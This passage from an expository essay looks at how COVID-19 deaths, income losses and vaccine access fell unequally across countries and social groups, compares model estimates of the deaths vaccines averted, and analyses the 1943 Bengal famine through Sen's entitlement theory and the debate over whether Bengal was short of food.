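
Age had an enormous effect on the IFR. Before vaccines, according to *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022), it was 0.002% at age 7, 0.06% at 30, 1% at 60 and 20% at 90. Age structure alone could therefore produce large differences between countries. *Estimating the COVID-19 infection fatality ratio accounting for seroreversion using statistical modelling* applied a single set of age-specific risks to typical populations and obtained an IFR of 0.24% for a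 low-income country and 1.1% for a high-income one. In these estimates for 15 July 2020, standardising for age removes most of the difference between Japan and Afghanistan and puts Peru above them both:

| Country | IFR, all ages | IFR, age-standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 2.09% | 0.85% |
| Japan | 1.75% | 0.54% |
| United Kingdom | 1.34% | 0.69% |
| United States | 0.91% | 0.52% |
| Peru | 0.84% | 0.91% |
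| Mexico | 0.63% | 0.72% |
| Afghanistan | 0.13% | 0.47% |

These figures, from *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio*, do not show that infection was consistently deadlier in poor countries. Portugal and Spain had some of the highest fatality ratios even after standardisation, possibly because the virus spread through care homes, while sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia had the lowest. But the study had antibody surveys from only 53 of its 190 countries and territories. It estimated the rest from factors such as obesity, smoking and the quality of health care, and took the effect of each illness largely from patients in American hospitals.

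Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries*, which used antibody surveys from those countries. They found that an infected person in a developing country was roughly twice as likely to die as an infected person of the same age in a high-income country. The infection fatality rate for whole populations was still about the same, near 0.5%, because developing countries' younger populations roughly offset their worse care. Older people in developing countries had also caught the virus about as often as the young, whereas several rich countries had partly shielded their older people.

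Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates*, offer some support for Levin and colleagues. They compared estimates for New York City with seven other sets, including those for England, Geneva, Stockholm, Mexico and Brazil. Below age 65, the IFR was higher where incomes were lower and inequality was greater, but above 65 they found no link with either. Eight sets of estimates are too few to settle the question, and New York does not fit the pattern well, since its younger adults died at higher rates than those of England or Belgium.

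Levin's twofold gap seems the better guide for countries that recorded infections and deaths reasonably well, because it rests more directly on observation. Extending it to countries that recorded neither would be a guess. Early in the pandemic, Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues used age, sex and prior illness to estimate an IFR of only 0.11% for western sub-Saharan Africa in *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates* (2020). They called such estimates lower bounds because the fatality risks they used came from countries with advanced hospitals.

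### Why Africa's death rates looked so low

By the end of 2021, WHO's African region had reported about 150,000 deaths, or 2.9% of the world total, according to *The impact of COVID-19 on all-cause mortality and life expectancy*. Researchers have attributed the low figure to the region's young population, to uncounted deaths, and to some protection that made infection less dangerous for Africans than for others of the same age.

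Undercounting was severe. Msemburi and colleagues estimated that excess deaths in the region were eight times the reported number, or about 1.2 million. That would be 8% of the global excess. Since the region has about a seventh of the world's people, its crude excess death rate would still be only a little over half the world average. In African countries that registered deaths, the ratio of excess to reported deaths ranged from about 1 in Tunisia to over 20 in Algeria, with 2.6 in South Africa and 12 in Egypt.

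Africa's young population can account for much of the remaining difference. The median age in sub-Saharan Africa is 18, and 3% of Africans are over 65, compared with 9% to 19% of people in Europe, the Americas and Asia (*The Conundrum of Low COVID-19 Mortality Burden in sub-Saharan Africa*).

A rough calculation can test whether age structure alone explains the region's death toll. One model suggests that more than 500 million people there had been infected by the end of 2021. If 1.2 million died, the IFR was about 0.24%, the same as age structure alone predicts for a low-income country. But estimates of the deaths differ widely. *Risk factors for mortality in COVID-19 patients in sub-Saharan Africa* cites a model that estimates three times the reported number, or about 450,000 deaths. The IFR would then be 0.09%, which would mean Africans were at lower risk than others of their age. The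 early Global Burden of Disease estimate of more than 2.1 million deaths would give an IFR of 0.42%, which would put them at higher risk.

Local evidence is limited, but some of it suggests that people in Africa had no special protection from COVID-19. In Lusaka, the capital of Zambia, researchers used burial records to estimate 3,212 excess deaths in 2020, an increase of 18.5%. *Using mortuary and burial data to place COVID-19 in Lusaka, Zambia* concludes that the city's epidemic was about as severe as epidemics elsewhere after accounting for age. Critically ill patients in Africa were also more likely to die than those in other regions. However, *Rethinking the evidence on COVID-19 in Africa* notes that reporters described mass graves in New York and in Manaus, Brazil, but none in Africa, where someone should have noticed large numbers of unrecorded deaths. Africa's young population and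 its undercounting of deaths are well documented, while a lower risk of death at a given age remains possible but unproven.

### Deprivation, occupation and race

Within rich countries the records are much better, and they show clear gaps. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistical agency, found that in England between 1 March and 17 April 2020, the age-standardised COVID-19 death rate was 55.1 per 100,000 in the most deprived tenth of areas and 25.3 in the least deprived, a ratio of 2.2. Poorer areas always have higher mortality, and the ratio for deaths from all causes over the same weeks was 1.9. COVID-19 therefore followed the usual social gradient and made it somewhat steeper.

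Occupation made a similar difference. The ONS recorded 31.4 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 men aged 20 to 64 in England and Wales between March and December 2020. The age-standardised rate for men in elementary occupations, such as cleaners, labourers and security guards, was 66.3. *Excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic among Californians 18–65 years of age* (Chen, Glymour and colleagues, 2021) found that deaths from all causes rose by 22% overall, but by 39% among food and farm workers and 59% among Latino workers in that sector.

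Americans of different races also died at very different rates in 2020. *Provisional Mortality Data — United States, 2020* (Ahmad, Cisewski and colleagues, 2021) gives age-standardised COVID-19 death rates per 100,000 of 187.8 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, 164.3 for Hispanic people, 151.1 for Black people, 72.5 for white people and 66.7 for Asian people. The Black rate was 2.1 times the white rate, compared with about 1.2 times for deaths from all causes in 2019. In 1918, by contrast, the usual gap between the non-white and white populations shrank.

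Most of these gaps seem to have arisen before patients reached hospital. *Hospitalization and Mortality among Black Patients and White Patients with Covid-19* (Price-Haywood, Burton and colleagues, 2020) examined a Louisiana hospital network. Black people made up 31% of the network's usual patients but 77% of those it admitted with COVID-19 and 71% of those who died. Once in hospital, they were no more likely to die than white patients who arrived in a similar condition. The study covers only one network and cannot rule out that some people arrived in worse condition because they had struggled to get care earlier.

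Prior illness explains only part of the inequality in deaths. In *Factors associated with COVID-19-related death using OpenSAFELY*, Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020) linked the health records of 17 million adults in England to deaths. After adjustment for many medical conditions, people in the most deprived fifth of areas still had about 1.8 times the risk of those in the least deprived fifth. The most likely main cause is therefore exposure. Cleaners and farm workers could not work from home, and many lived in crowded households where one infection led to several. However, the occupational figures cannot separate infection at work from infection at home, because the same people often faced both risks.

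### Gaps that narrowed, widened or reversed

The groups at greatest risk changed as the pandemic went on. In England's first wave, Black African men died at 3.7 times the rate of white British men of the same age, and Bangladeshi men at 3.0 times, according to the ONS. In the second wave, which began in September 2020, the ratio rose to 5.0 for Bangladeshi men and from 2.2 to 3.4 for Pakistani men, while the ratio for Black African men fell. Where people lived, their jobs, their households and their health accounted for much, but not all, of the excess risk in most groups. Biological differences between ethnic groups can't easily explain such a rapid change, since the groups' biology did not change within a year.

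Johnson and Keating (2022), in the Washington Post article *Whites now more likely to die from covid than Blacks*, found that the age-adjusted death rate for white people in the United States overtook the rate for Black people in late October 2021. The Black rate was higher again during the Omicron wave that winter, and then the white rate overtook it once more. The virus had spread from large cities into mostly white rural areas. Many white conservatives had refused vaccination and masks, and white people's greater average wealth did not protect those who refused.

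The reversal occurred only in particular months, but over the whole pandemic Black Americans died at a higher age-standardised rate than white Americans, because the first year was so much worse for them.

### Lost income and schooling

The economic damage was worst for poor people. The World Bank estimates in *Poverty and Shared Prosperity 2022* that the number of people in extreme poverty rose by about 70 million in 2020, the largest one-year increase since it began tracking global poverty in 1990. The poorest 40% of the world's people lost about 4% of their income on average, twice the share lost by the richest 20%.

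In *COVID-19 and Global Income Inequality* (2021), the Princeton economist Angus Deaton showed that income per head fell further in richer countries in 2020, and he warned against assuming that poor countries lost more. Inequality between countries decreased if each country counts equally, but it increased if countries are weighted by population, mainly because of India's slump. His income comparison does not depend on death counts, but his claim that rich countries had more deaths per head relied on reported deaths, which are flawed.

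Government aid could also more than offset the economic shock. In the United States, the Census Bureau's supplemental poverty rate, which takes benefits and tax credits into account, fell from nearly 12% in 2019 to 9.1% in 2020 and 7.8% in 2021. It rose to 12.4% in 2022, after most emergency payments had ended. Few poor countries could borrow enough to provide similar aid.

School closures did the most harm to children with the least help at home. *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Engzell, Frey and Verhagen, 2021) compared test results in Dutch primary schools before and after an eight-week closure. Pupils had learned little or nothing at home, and the loss was up to 60% larger among children of less-educated parents. The Netherlands was close to a best case because its closure was short and its internet access excellent. For low- and middle-income countries,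 the World Bank, UNESCO and UNICEF estimated in 2022 that the share of ten-year-olds unable to read a simple text had risen from 57% to 70%. The 70% figure is simulated, since few of those countries had tested their pupils.

The richest people gained wealth. Chancel, Piketty and colleagues report in the *World Inequality Report 2022* that billionaires' share of the world's household wealth grew from slightly over 2% at the start of the pandemic to 3.5% in 2021. The charity Oxfam calculated in *Inequality Kills* (2022) that the ten richest men doubled their combined fortune, from $700 billion to $1.5 trillion, between March 2020 and November 2021. Part of that gain only recovered recent losses, because March 2020 was close to the bottom of a stock-market crash. But share prices passed their earlier peak within months, helped by low interest rates and government spending, while most people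 who had lost wages owned no shares.

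## Access to COVID-19 vaccines

There was no effective vaccine during the 1918 influenza pandemic. In the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccination outside clinical trials began on 8 December 2020. By 8 December 2021, 69% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with 3.6% in low-income countries, according to Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*. The theory of fundamental causes predicts this kind of gap while a remedy is scarce.

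By 1 October 2021, low-income countries had given 3.6 doses per 100 people and lower-middle-income countries slightly more than 40, while high- and upper-middle-income countries averaged over 100. Low-income countries have 8% of the world's people but had given less than 1% of the doses. A year later, 77% of people in high- and upper-middle-income countries had completed the initial course, compared with 50% in the two poorer groups combined. Coverage was lower in low-income countries alone. Only one in ten of them had vaccinated 40% of its people by then, although WHO had wanted every country to do so by the end of 2021.

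### How the delay arose

Rich governments ordered vaccines before anyone knew which ones would work. Under an advance purchase agreement, a government commits money to a company for future doses, so the company can build up production without waiting for approval. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these agreements came to $42.7 billion, more than half of the $79.4 billion the world spent developing and delivering the vaccines. The money made vaccines arrive sooner for everybody, but it also gave the governments that paid it priority for doses.

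Health agencies had expected unequal access because of the 2009 influenza pandemic. According to Gavi (2023), an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, wealthy countries bought up the vaccine then and left almost none for the rest of the world. Gavi, WHO, UNICEF and a research funder called CEPI therefore set up COVAX in April 2020 to buy vaccines jointly for all countries. COVAX planned to supply up to 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. About 950 million of these would go free to 92 poorer countries, enough for roughly 20% of their people, which would cover health workers, older people and others at high risk.

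COVAX's first doses reached people in poorer countries only 39 days after rich countries began vaccinating. But COVAX had few doses to send, partly because it depended on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In April 2021, during a severe wave of infections, the Indian government in effect banned vaccine exports, and COVAX lost hundreds of millions of doses it had expected that year. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), which COVAX's partner agencies commissioned, identifies dependence on a single source as the main limit on supply before 2022.

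The doses that African countries lost to the export ban saved lives in India, which is itself a lower-middle-income country. Gavi estimates that India's vaccination campaign, which mostly used the Serum Institute's vaccine, averted 3.6 million deaths in 2021. Rich countries share responsibility for the shortage because they left so few doses available elsewhere. Watson and colleagues attribute COVAX's shortage partly to countries that had obtained a disproportionate share of the supply, and partly to companies that did not meet their contracts with COVAX.

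By the end of 2021 COVAX had nevertheless delivered 830 million doses to the 92 countries, and it reached 950 million in mid-January. It had almost met its delivery target, but the poorest countries were still far below 20% coverage. Many of the doses had come late in the year, and governments needed refrigerators, transport and trained staff to administer them. The money for these often arrived after it was needed. At the start of 2022, 34 of the 92 countries had vaccinated less than 10% of their people, and 28 of those were in Africa.

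CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year* reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo returned over 1.3 million donated doses, that misinformation discouraged vaccination in Nigeria and the United States, and that fighting kept uptake low in Yemen. During 2022, COVAX had more vaccine than countries wanted and renegotiated its contracts to limit waste. A shortage of doses therefore explains low coverage in 2021 much better than in late 2022.

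National coverage is also a crude measure of protection, because the risk of dying was concentrated among older people. By December 2022, two years after vaccination began, 67% of older people in the 92 countries had completed the initial course, compared with 54% of all residents, according to Gavi. In the African countries among them, the figure for older people was 49%.

### Deaths averted in the first year

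Watson and colleagues simulated how many people would have died without vaccines in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. Their model divides each population by age and moves people through stages of infection, illness and recovery. They adjusted the rate of transmission over time until the simulated deaths matched each country's actual deaths, then reran the simulation with the same transmission trend but no vaccines. The difference in deaths between the two runs estimates the number of deaths that vaccination averted.

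When fitted to excess deaths, the model estimated that 31.4 million people would have died of COVID-19 without vaccines in the year to 8 December 2021, and that vaccination averted 19.8 million of these deaths, or 63%. About four-fifths of the benefit came from protecting the vaccinated people themselves, and the rest from slower spread and less crowded hospitals. When fitted to officially reported deaths instead, the model estimated that vaccination averted 14.4 million deaths.

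| Income group | Fully vaccinated, 8 December 2021 | Deaths averted | Deaths averted per 10,000 people | Further deaths averted at 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 68.8% | 8,004,000 | 66.2 | 20 |
| Upper-middle | 50.1% | 4,230,000 | 37.0 | 51,110 |
| Lower-middle | 29.8% | 7,401,000 | 22.2 | 347,500 |
| Low | 3.6% | 180,300 | 2.7 | 200,000 |

The last column comes from a second simulation, in which every country that had missed WHO's 40% target met it exactly. Worldwide, this would have averted another 599,300 deaths. If the countries that COVAX supported had instead met its lower target of 20%, they would have averted another 156,900 deaths, 81,750 of them in low-income countries.

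Vaccines averted 180,300 deaths in low-income countries. Coverage of 20% would have averted 81,750 more, or 45% of that number, and coverage of 40% would have averted 200,000 more, or 111%. The paper's summary describes the larger gain as "an additional 111%" of deaths averted, which is confusing because it sounds as if vaccines could have prevented more deaths than occurred.

Watson also told reporters that meeting WHO's targets could have prevented roughly one in five COVID-19 deaths in low-income countries. This figure compares the same 200,000 preventable deaths with the total number of deaths. The model estimates 1,087,000 excess deaths in those countries from the start of the pandemic to December 2021, and 200,000 is 18% of that. "One in five" is a better measure of the harm the shortage did than the 111%, which is large because so few people in poor countries had been vaccinated. Some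 of the 1,087,000 died before any vaccine existed, so the share of later deaths that vaccination could have prevented must be higher than 18%.

Even with 40% coverage, low-income countries would have averted only about 5.7 deaths per 10,000 people, less than a tenth of the rate in high-income countries. They have far fewer old people to save, and they had less access to the more effective mRNA vaccines. The simulation also increased their vaccinations by the same proportion throughout the year but didn't start them any sooner.

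Another reason is that the model assumes governments would have relaxed restrictions even without vaccines. Britain relaxed its restrictions because so many people were vaccinated, and the virus then spread more freely. Without vaccines, a government facing as many deaths as in the simulation would probably have kept its restrictions. This assumption raises the estimate most for countries that vaccinated widely and reopened, which were mainly rich. Watson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they had no good way to predict how governments would have behaved.

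Other weaknesses could make the estimate for poor countries too low or too high. The model assumes that infected people of the same age have the same risk of death wherever they live. If Levin and colleagues are right that the risk was about twice as high in developing countries, vaccines could have saved more lives there than the model estimates. But the figure of 180,300 deaths averted depends on excess deaths that were mostly estimated by a model. Using reported deaths instead lowers the figure to 20,380.

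### More doses or earlier doses

Poor countries received fewer doses than rich ones and received them later. Researchers separated the effects of these two problems in a model of 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries covering the year to 1 October 2021. In one simulation, each country vaccinated people at the same daily rate per head as the United States. Deaths fell by 54% to 94%, depending on the country, with the largest reductions in Afghanistan and Uganda. Indonesia would have had 149,000 fewer deaths.

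In the other simulation, each country had only the doses it actually received but began vaccinating on 14 December 2020, the same day as the United States. This was one to four months earlier than the real start dates. Deaths fell by 6% to 50%, but for most of these countries the number of doses mattered more than the starting date. Morocco benefited most, because it had a reasonable number of doses and could have used them before the Delta variant arrived. Zambia would have started four months earlier, but with so few doses that it would have averted only about 4,000 deaths.

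These reductions are much larger than Watson's one in five, mainly because the American pace of vaccination is a far more demanding standard than 40% coverage by December. The simulation also adds the extra doses without accounting for whether factories could have made them or who would have gone without. The same researchers calculated what it would have taken to save as many lives through restrictions alone. Nearly half of the countries would have had to cut transmission by a further 40% or more for four months, which few poor countries could have afforded.

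COVAX commissioned Imperial College London, where Watson's team works, to estimate the programme's effect. According to Gavi, by late 2021 COVAX had supplied 24% of the doses in the 92 countries but accounted for only 13% of the deaths averted there, or 857,000. The most likely reason for the difference is late delivery. By the end of 2022, COVAX had averted 2.7 million deaths in those countries, out of 13.3 million averted by vaccines from all suppliers, according to a later Gavi paper. In low-income countries, COVAX accounted for three-quarters of the deaths averted. These estimates come from the same family of models as Watson's, so they share its assumptions. They also assume that countries would not otherwise have had the doses COVAX supplied, which is more plausible for Malawi than for India.

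Faster development would also have helped. Imperial College London's *Imperial modelling shows 100 Days Mission could have saved 8 million lives* describes a simulation in which countries begin using vaccines within 100 days. In the simulation, more than eight million additional people survive, and less wealthy countries benefit most. This result depends on those countries receiving the vaccines, which was the difficulty in 2021.

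### Why a later estimate is so much lower

In 2025 another team estimated that vaccines had saved only 2.5 million lives worldwide by October 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. About 1.1 million of those lives were saved before the Omicron variant appeared in late November 2021. Watson's figure for almost the same period is 18 times as high. The later estimate works out to about 5,400 doses per life saved, compared with about 280 on Watson's.

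The later team used a simple multiplication instead of simulating an epidemic. For each age group, they multiplied the number of vaccinated people by the share who would otherwise have caught the virus, the risk of death if infected, and the vaccine's effectiveness against death. For people over 70 living outside care homes, they assumed that 20% of those vaccinated would have been infected before Omicron, that 1.8% of these would have died, and that vaccines prevented 75% of such deaths. This gives 2.7 lives saved per 1,000 people vaccinated (0.20 × 0.018 × 0.75). With the same risk of death, but 60% infected and 90% of deaths prevented, the estimate would be 9.7. Neither set of assumptions is absurd, and nobody can check directly how many people would have caught the virus.

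The simpler method leaves out people whom vaccination protected indirectly, by slowing the spread of the virus or keeping hospital beds free. It also counts only deaths from COVID-19 itself. An infection rate of 20% seems low for countries that reopened while Delta was spreading.

Watson's estimate that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths, by contrast, is probably too high. It implies that without vaccines about 31 million people, or 0.5% of everyone outside China, would have died in a single year. Levin and colleagues put the risk of death per infection near 0.5% for whole populations, so almost everybody would have had to catch the virus that year, unless Delta and overcrowded hospitals, which the model allows for, had made it much deadlier. Even then, people would surely have become more cautious long before that many had died.

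A third method relies more on observed deaths. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* reports on a working paper that used regression to estimate how excess deaths changed as vaccination progressed in 43 countries, then extended the result to 141. The paper estimates that vaccines had saved 2.4 million lives by August 2021. This method does not require simulating an epidemic without vaccines, but it can also be wrong, because countries that vaccinated quickly differed from the others in many ways.

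The working paper also estimates that sharing the existing doses equitably would have saved another 670,000 lives. Unlike the simulations that add doses for poor countries, this one takes doses from countries that had already vaccinated many people. Yet by the paper's estimate, equal sharing would have reduced the economic value of the lives saved by $1.8 trillion. Economists often value a reduction in the risk of death by what people would pay for it, which depends on their income. The paper therefore values an American life at $7.2 million and an Afghan one at $60,000. Valuing lives this way turns unequal incomes into a reason to favor the survival of richer people, so counts of deaths are a better basis for judging who was harmed.

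If vaccines saved fewer lives than Watson's team believes, a shortage of vaccines presumably caused fewer deaths too. Dividing the 599,300 deaths from the missed 40% target by 18 would leave about 33,000, but the two methods may not differ by the same factor in every country. The result also depends, at least as much, on the standard used to measure the shortfall. The 2025 team calculated that vaccines could have saved 4.6 million lives if the whole world had received the best ones before Omicron. By that standard, the world failed to save 2.1 million people. That is several times Watson's estimate of deaths from the missed target, even though the 2025 team's estimate of lives saved is far lower than Watson's. Unequal supply, hesitancy and slow campaigns all contributed to the 2.1 million.

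Unequal access could therefore have caused tens of thousands of deaths or more than a million, depending on the model and on what one thinks the world could have achieved, but none of the estimates is zero. The coverage figures are much firmer, and they show that the poorest countries waited longest for vaccines.

### The Pandemic Agreement

On 20 May 2025, WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly, which WHO describes as legally binding. They left one of its central parts, an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", for later. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would get rapid and equitable access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Poorer countries would have a claim on vaccines before a pandemic began, instead of competing for them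 with cash. That claim alone would not have stopped India from keeping its doses in April 2021, or paid for refrigerators in the Congo.

The annex was still unfinished in late 2026. In July, member states agreed that they needed more talks (WHO, 2026). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the September round ended without consensus on which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and sequence databases should take part, or how an advisory group should be set up and whom it should report to. Some delegations saw no reason to hurry when so much was at stake. One of the agreement's original architects disagreed and warned about the effects of delay in *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026).

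Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks in November (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). After that month's round, member states recommitted to finishing the annex in time for the May 2027 World Health Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

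## The Bengal famine of 1943 and other famines

Food, unlike a vaccine, does not have to be invented after the hazard appears. Bengal, a province of British India with about 60 million people, had millions of tons of rice in 1943. The authorities kept workers in Calcutta, the provincial capital, supplied while people starved in the surrounding countryside.

The official Famine Inquiry Commission put the death toll at about 1.5 million, but the member responsible for that figure later said it was too low. *Poverty and Famines* (Sen, 1981) estimates around 3 million, and *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* (Siegel, 2018) gives 3.5 million. The Commission counted deaths only until June 1944, whereas Sen included deaths up to 1946 because epidemics kept mortality above normal long after the starvation ended. A toll of 3 million would be about 5% of Bengal's people, close to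 the highest estimate of the share of the world's population killed by the 1918 influenza.

Deaths from starvation peaked around September and October 1943. The overall death rate peaked in December, the month of Bengal's largest harvest on record, as malaria and other diseases spread among weakened people. Epidemics can also kill people who have enough to eat, so deaths were probably distributed somewhat less unequally than hunger.

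### War, prices and the feeding of Calcutta

Japan captured Rangoon in March 1942, which ended Bengal's imports of Burmese rice. Fearing an invasion, officials removed about 40,000 tons of rice from coastal districts and took away or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more passengers. Ó Gráda's *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (2010) notes that this policy damaged the livelihoods of fishermen and boatmen, who were already among the most vulnerable people in the province. In October a cyclone struck the western coast, and a fungus then attacked the rice. The winter crop usually supplied almost three-quarters of Bengal's rice, and official estimates put it 17% below its average for the previous four years.

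In December 1941, rice cost about 7 rupees a maund (82 pounds, or 37 kilograms) on Calcutta's wholesale market. A year later it cost about twice as much. The price passed 30 rupees in May 1943 and reached 37 in August, and by October buyers in Chittagong were reportedly paying 80. The government printed money to finance much of its war spending, so people with war-related jobs could outbid others for food. Farmers and traders held back rice because they expected to sell it for more later. Other provinces had also banned grain exports, which kept cheaper rice out of Bengal.

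Calcutta produced more than half of India's war-related output, and officials called its essential workers "priority classes". Employers' food schemes, run with government help, covered about 790,000 employees, and public arrangements covered another 300,000. The workers' dependants also benefited. From March 1943 the Bengal government bought rice for the city in the rural districts at market prices. These purchases drove prices up very sharply, which made food harder to afford in the villages.

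Starving villagers walked to Calcutta. By October the city had at least 100,000 sick and starving destitute people, and relief organisations disposed of 3,363 bodies that month. The government then passed an ordinance letting it move destitute people out of the city. Even so, Sen thinks that villagers who had reached Calcutta were much more likely to survive than those who stayed in the countryside.

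The officials who could have sent more food were even further away. In January 1943 the Viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, told Bengal's premier to find more rice for Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short". By July Linlithgow was urgently asking London for grain, but the War Cabinet offered only small amounts, and in September it decided not to divert ships. Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, wrote in his diary that Churchill might be right to think the starvation of "under-fed Bengalis" less serious for the war than that of "sturdy Greeks". Amery added that Churchill made too little allowance for Britain's sense of responsibility towards its empire.

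### How a person loses the ability to obtain food

Sen wanted to explain how people can starve in a place that has food. He started with what a person owns, which may be land, tools and animals, or only the ability to work. The person can eat what they grow, sell their labour or goods to buy food, and claim any rations or benefits the state provides. Their entitlement is everything they can legally obtain in these ways, and they starve if it doesn't include enough food.

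A person can lose their entitlement by losing what they own, as when a farmer's cattle die or a family sells its land. They can also keep everything they own and find that it no longer buys enough. For someone who sells one thing and buys food with the money, the calculation is simple:

Food a person can buy = amount sold × price of what they sell ÷ price of food

Suppose a labourer earns 12 rupees a month and rice costs 0.20 rupees a kilogram. His wage buys 60 kilograms, and his family needs 45. If the price of rice triples to 0.60 rupees and his wage stays the same, he can buy only 20 kilograms, less than half of what his family needs. A neighbouring sharecropper who keeps 60 kilograms of his crop a month still has that much. The labourer's family starves even if the village has as much rice as before.

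Something similar happened in Birbhum, a district in western Bengal. Between December 1941 and May 1943, the daily wage of an unskilled farm labourer rose by 35%, but the price of rice rose to more than five and a half times its earlier level. A day's work bought only 24% as much rice as before. Barbers did even worse. By the summer of 1943, a haircut bought less than a fifth as much rice as in December 1941. People who could barely afford rice also stopped buying fish, milk and handmade goods, so many sellers had fewer customers as well as worse prices.

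Sen acknowledges that the theory leaves out looting and other illegal ways of getting food, and that it explains starvation better than deaths from epidemics. In Bengal, however, people mostly obeyed the law, and they died in front of well-stocked shops that the state was protecting.

### Who became destitute and who died

The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and two colleagues surveyed a fifth of the families in 386 Bengal villages after the famine. Sen used their data to calculate what share of families in each occupation became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944:

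| Family's occupation | Became destitute |
|---|---|
| Fishing | 9.6% |
| Transport | 6.0% |
| Husking rice | 4.7% |
| Farm labour | 4.6% |
| Crafts | 3.8% |
| Other labour | 3.7% |
| Trade | 2.2% |
| Professions and services | 2.1% |
| Owning land but not farming it | 1.6% |
| Farming as peasants or sharecroppers | 1.3% |

Fishing families became destitute at more than seven times the rate of peasants and sharecroppers, and farm labourers at three and a half times the rate. The figure for transport workers is less reliable because the sample was small. Farm labourers were so numerous that they made up by far the largest group of destitutes.

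The larger survey measured destitution, not deaths, and because it was done after the famine, it may have missed families that had died out. A smaller study of five villages in Faridpur district in early 1944 comes closer to measuring deaths. It found that 40% of farm labourers' families had been "wiped off" during 1943, which presumably means they had died or scattered, compared with 10% of artisans' families and 6% of peasants' and sharecroppers' families. Only landlords' and office employees' families had lower rates. Five villages in a badly affected district cannot represent all of Bengal, but the occupations rank in much the same order as in the larger survey.

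Poverty alone does not explain this order. As Sen points out, sharecroppers were often no better off in normal times than the barbers or weavers who suffered more in a famine. But sharecroppers received part of the harvest and could eat it, while barbers had to buy rice at the market price.

Where people died also fits his theory fairly well. Ó Gráda found that nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths between mid-1943 and mid-1944 occurred in eastern Bengal, although the west had lost more of its crop. Across 24 districts, the size of the crop loss did not predict the rise in the death rate. Mortality rose more where the population was dense and fewer young people could read. Eastern districts usually needed rice from elsewhere, and at the height of the famine rice cost much more there than in the west.

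### Land, tools and debts

Families sold what they could to buy food. *Professor Sen's explanations examined* quotes the Famine Inquiry Commission's list of what labourers and artisans sold to more fortunate neighbours, which included cooking utensils, clothes, animals, tools, and the doors and windows of their homes. An artisan who had sold his tools could not easily go back to work when rice became cheaper.

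People with land sold or mortgaged that too. Ó Gráda reports 1.7 million land transfers in 1943, and 22.9% of families sold or mortgaged at least part of their rice land. Land prices rose slightly in rupees, but rice prices rose far more, so an acre bought much less food than before the war. In one set of surveys, the share of families in debt rose from 30% in 1943 to 57% in 1944 and was still 54% in 1946.

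Earlier land sales may also have made the famine worse. During the Great Depression of the 1930s, many small farmers sold their land and became sharecroppers or labourers. Paul (2024), in *1930-1943*, found that famine was more severe in districts where more land had changed hands in that decade, especially where sharecroppers had been in conflict with landlords. He measured severity on a rough four-point scale, and the link is a correlation. A causal link is plausible, though, because a family that had sold its land in 1935 had to buy its rice in 1943 or hand over part of its crop to a landlord.

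### Whether Bengal was short of food

Sen argued that Bengal had enough rice. By his figures, the supply in 1943 was about 5% below the average for the previous five years but 13% above the supply in 1941, when there was no famine. With wheat included, he estimated that there was about 9% more grain per person than in 1941. He concluded that the famine came from wartime inflation, speculation and panic buying, which made food too expensive for people whose incomes had not kept up.

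The agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick has attacked this argument since 1986. *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics* (Bowbrick, 2020) argues that the production figures could be wrong by 50% in either direction, which makes small differences between years meaningless. It adds that if total supply had not fallen, some people must have eaten two to six times as much as usual, which Bowbrick considers impossible. His point about the figures is strong, but his accusations of fraud are much less convincing. So is his claim that nobody has contested his criticisms, since Sen replied in print in 1986 and 1987. Bowbrick was still making his case this year in *Ethical and Economic Problems with Elahi's Paper* (Bowbrick, 2026), against a writer who had called the dispute largely semantic.

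The historian Mark Tauger focuses on the fungus. Plant scientists found that the 1942 strain was exceptionally virulent, that no common variety of rice resisted it, and that the weather helped it spread throughout Bengal. According to Paul, the economic historian Omkar Goswami also concluded that a failed harvest had reduced the food supply. Tauger adds that Sen's production figures were mainly forecasts made before the harvest, so they could have missed much of the damage.

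In a 2011 exchange with Tauger in the *New York Review of Books*, Sen replied that he had used the Famine Inquiry Commission's corrected figures. He also pointed out, correctly, that crop measurements from research stations in two of Bengal's 27 districts could not establish a total for the province. But the Commission's correction, as Sen described it, mainly changed the estimated area under rice, whereas a fungus reduces the yield per acre. Tauger says the yield estimates still came from the forecasts. Nobody has a reliable figure for the harvest of late 1942.

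Ó Gráda gets around this problem by asking where the missing rice was. If traders and farmers had hidden large amounts, searches should have found some of it. In June 1943 village committees and 30,000 temporary workers took stock of rice in the countryside and found about 300,000 tons, almost all of which the Bengal government said was needed locally. In August, 2,850 officers visited 250,000 premises in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah over two days and found about a month's supply. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July 1943, only 43 concerned rice. Prices also fell less in early 1944 than they should have if hoarders had then released large stocks.

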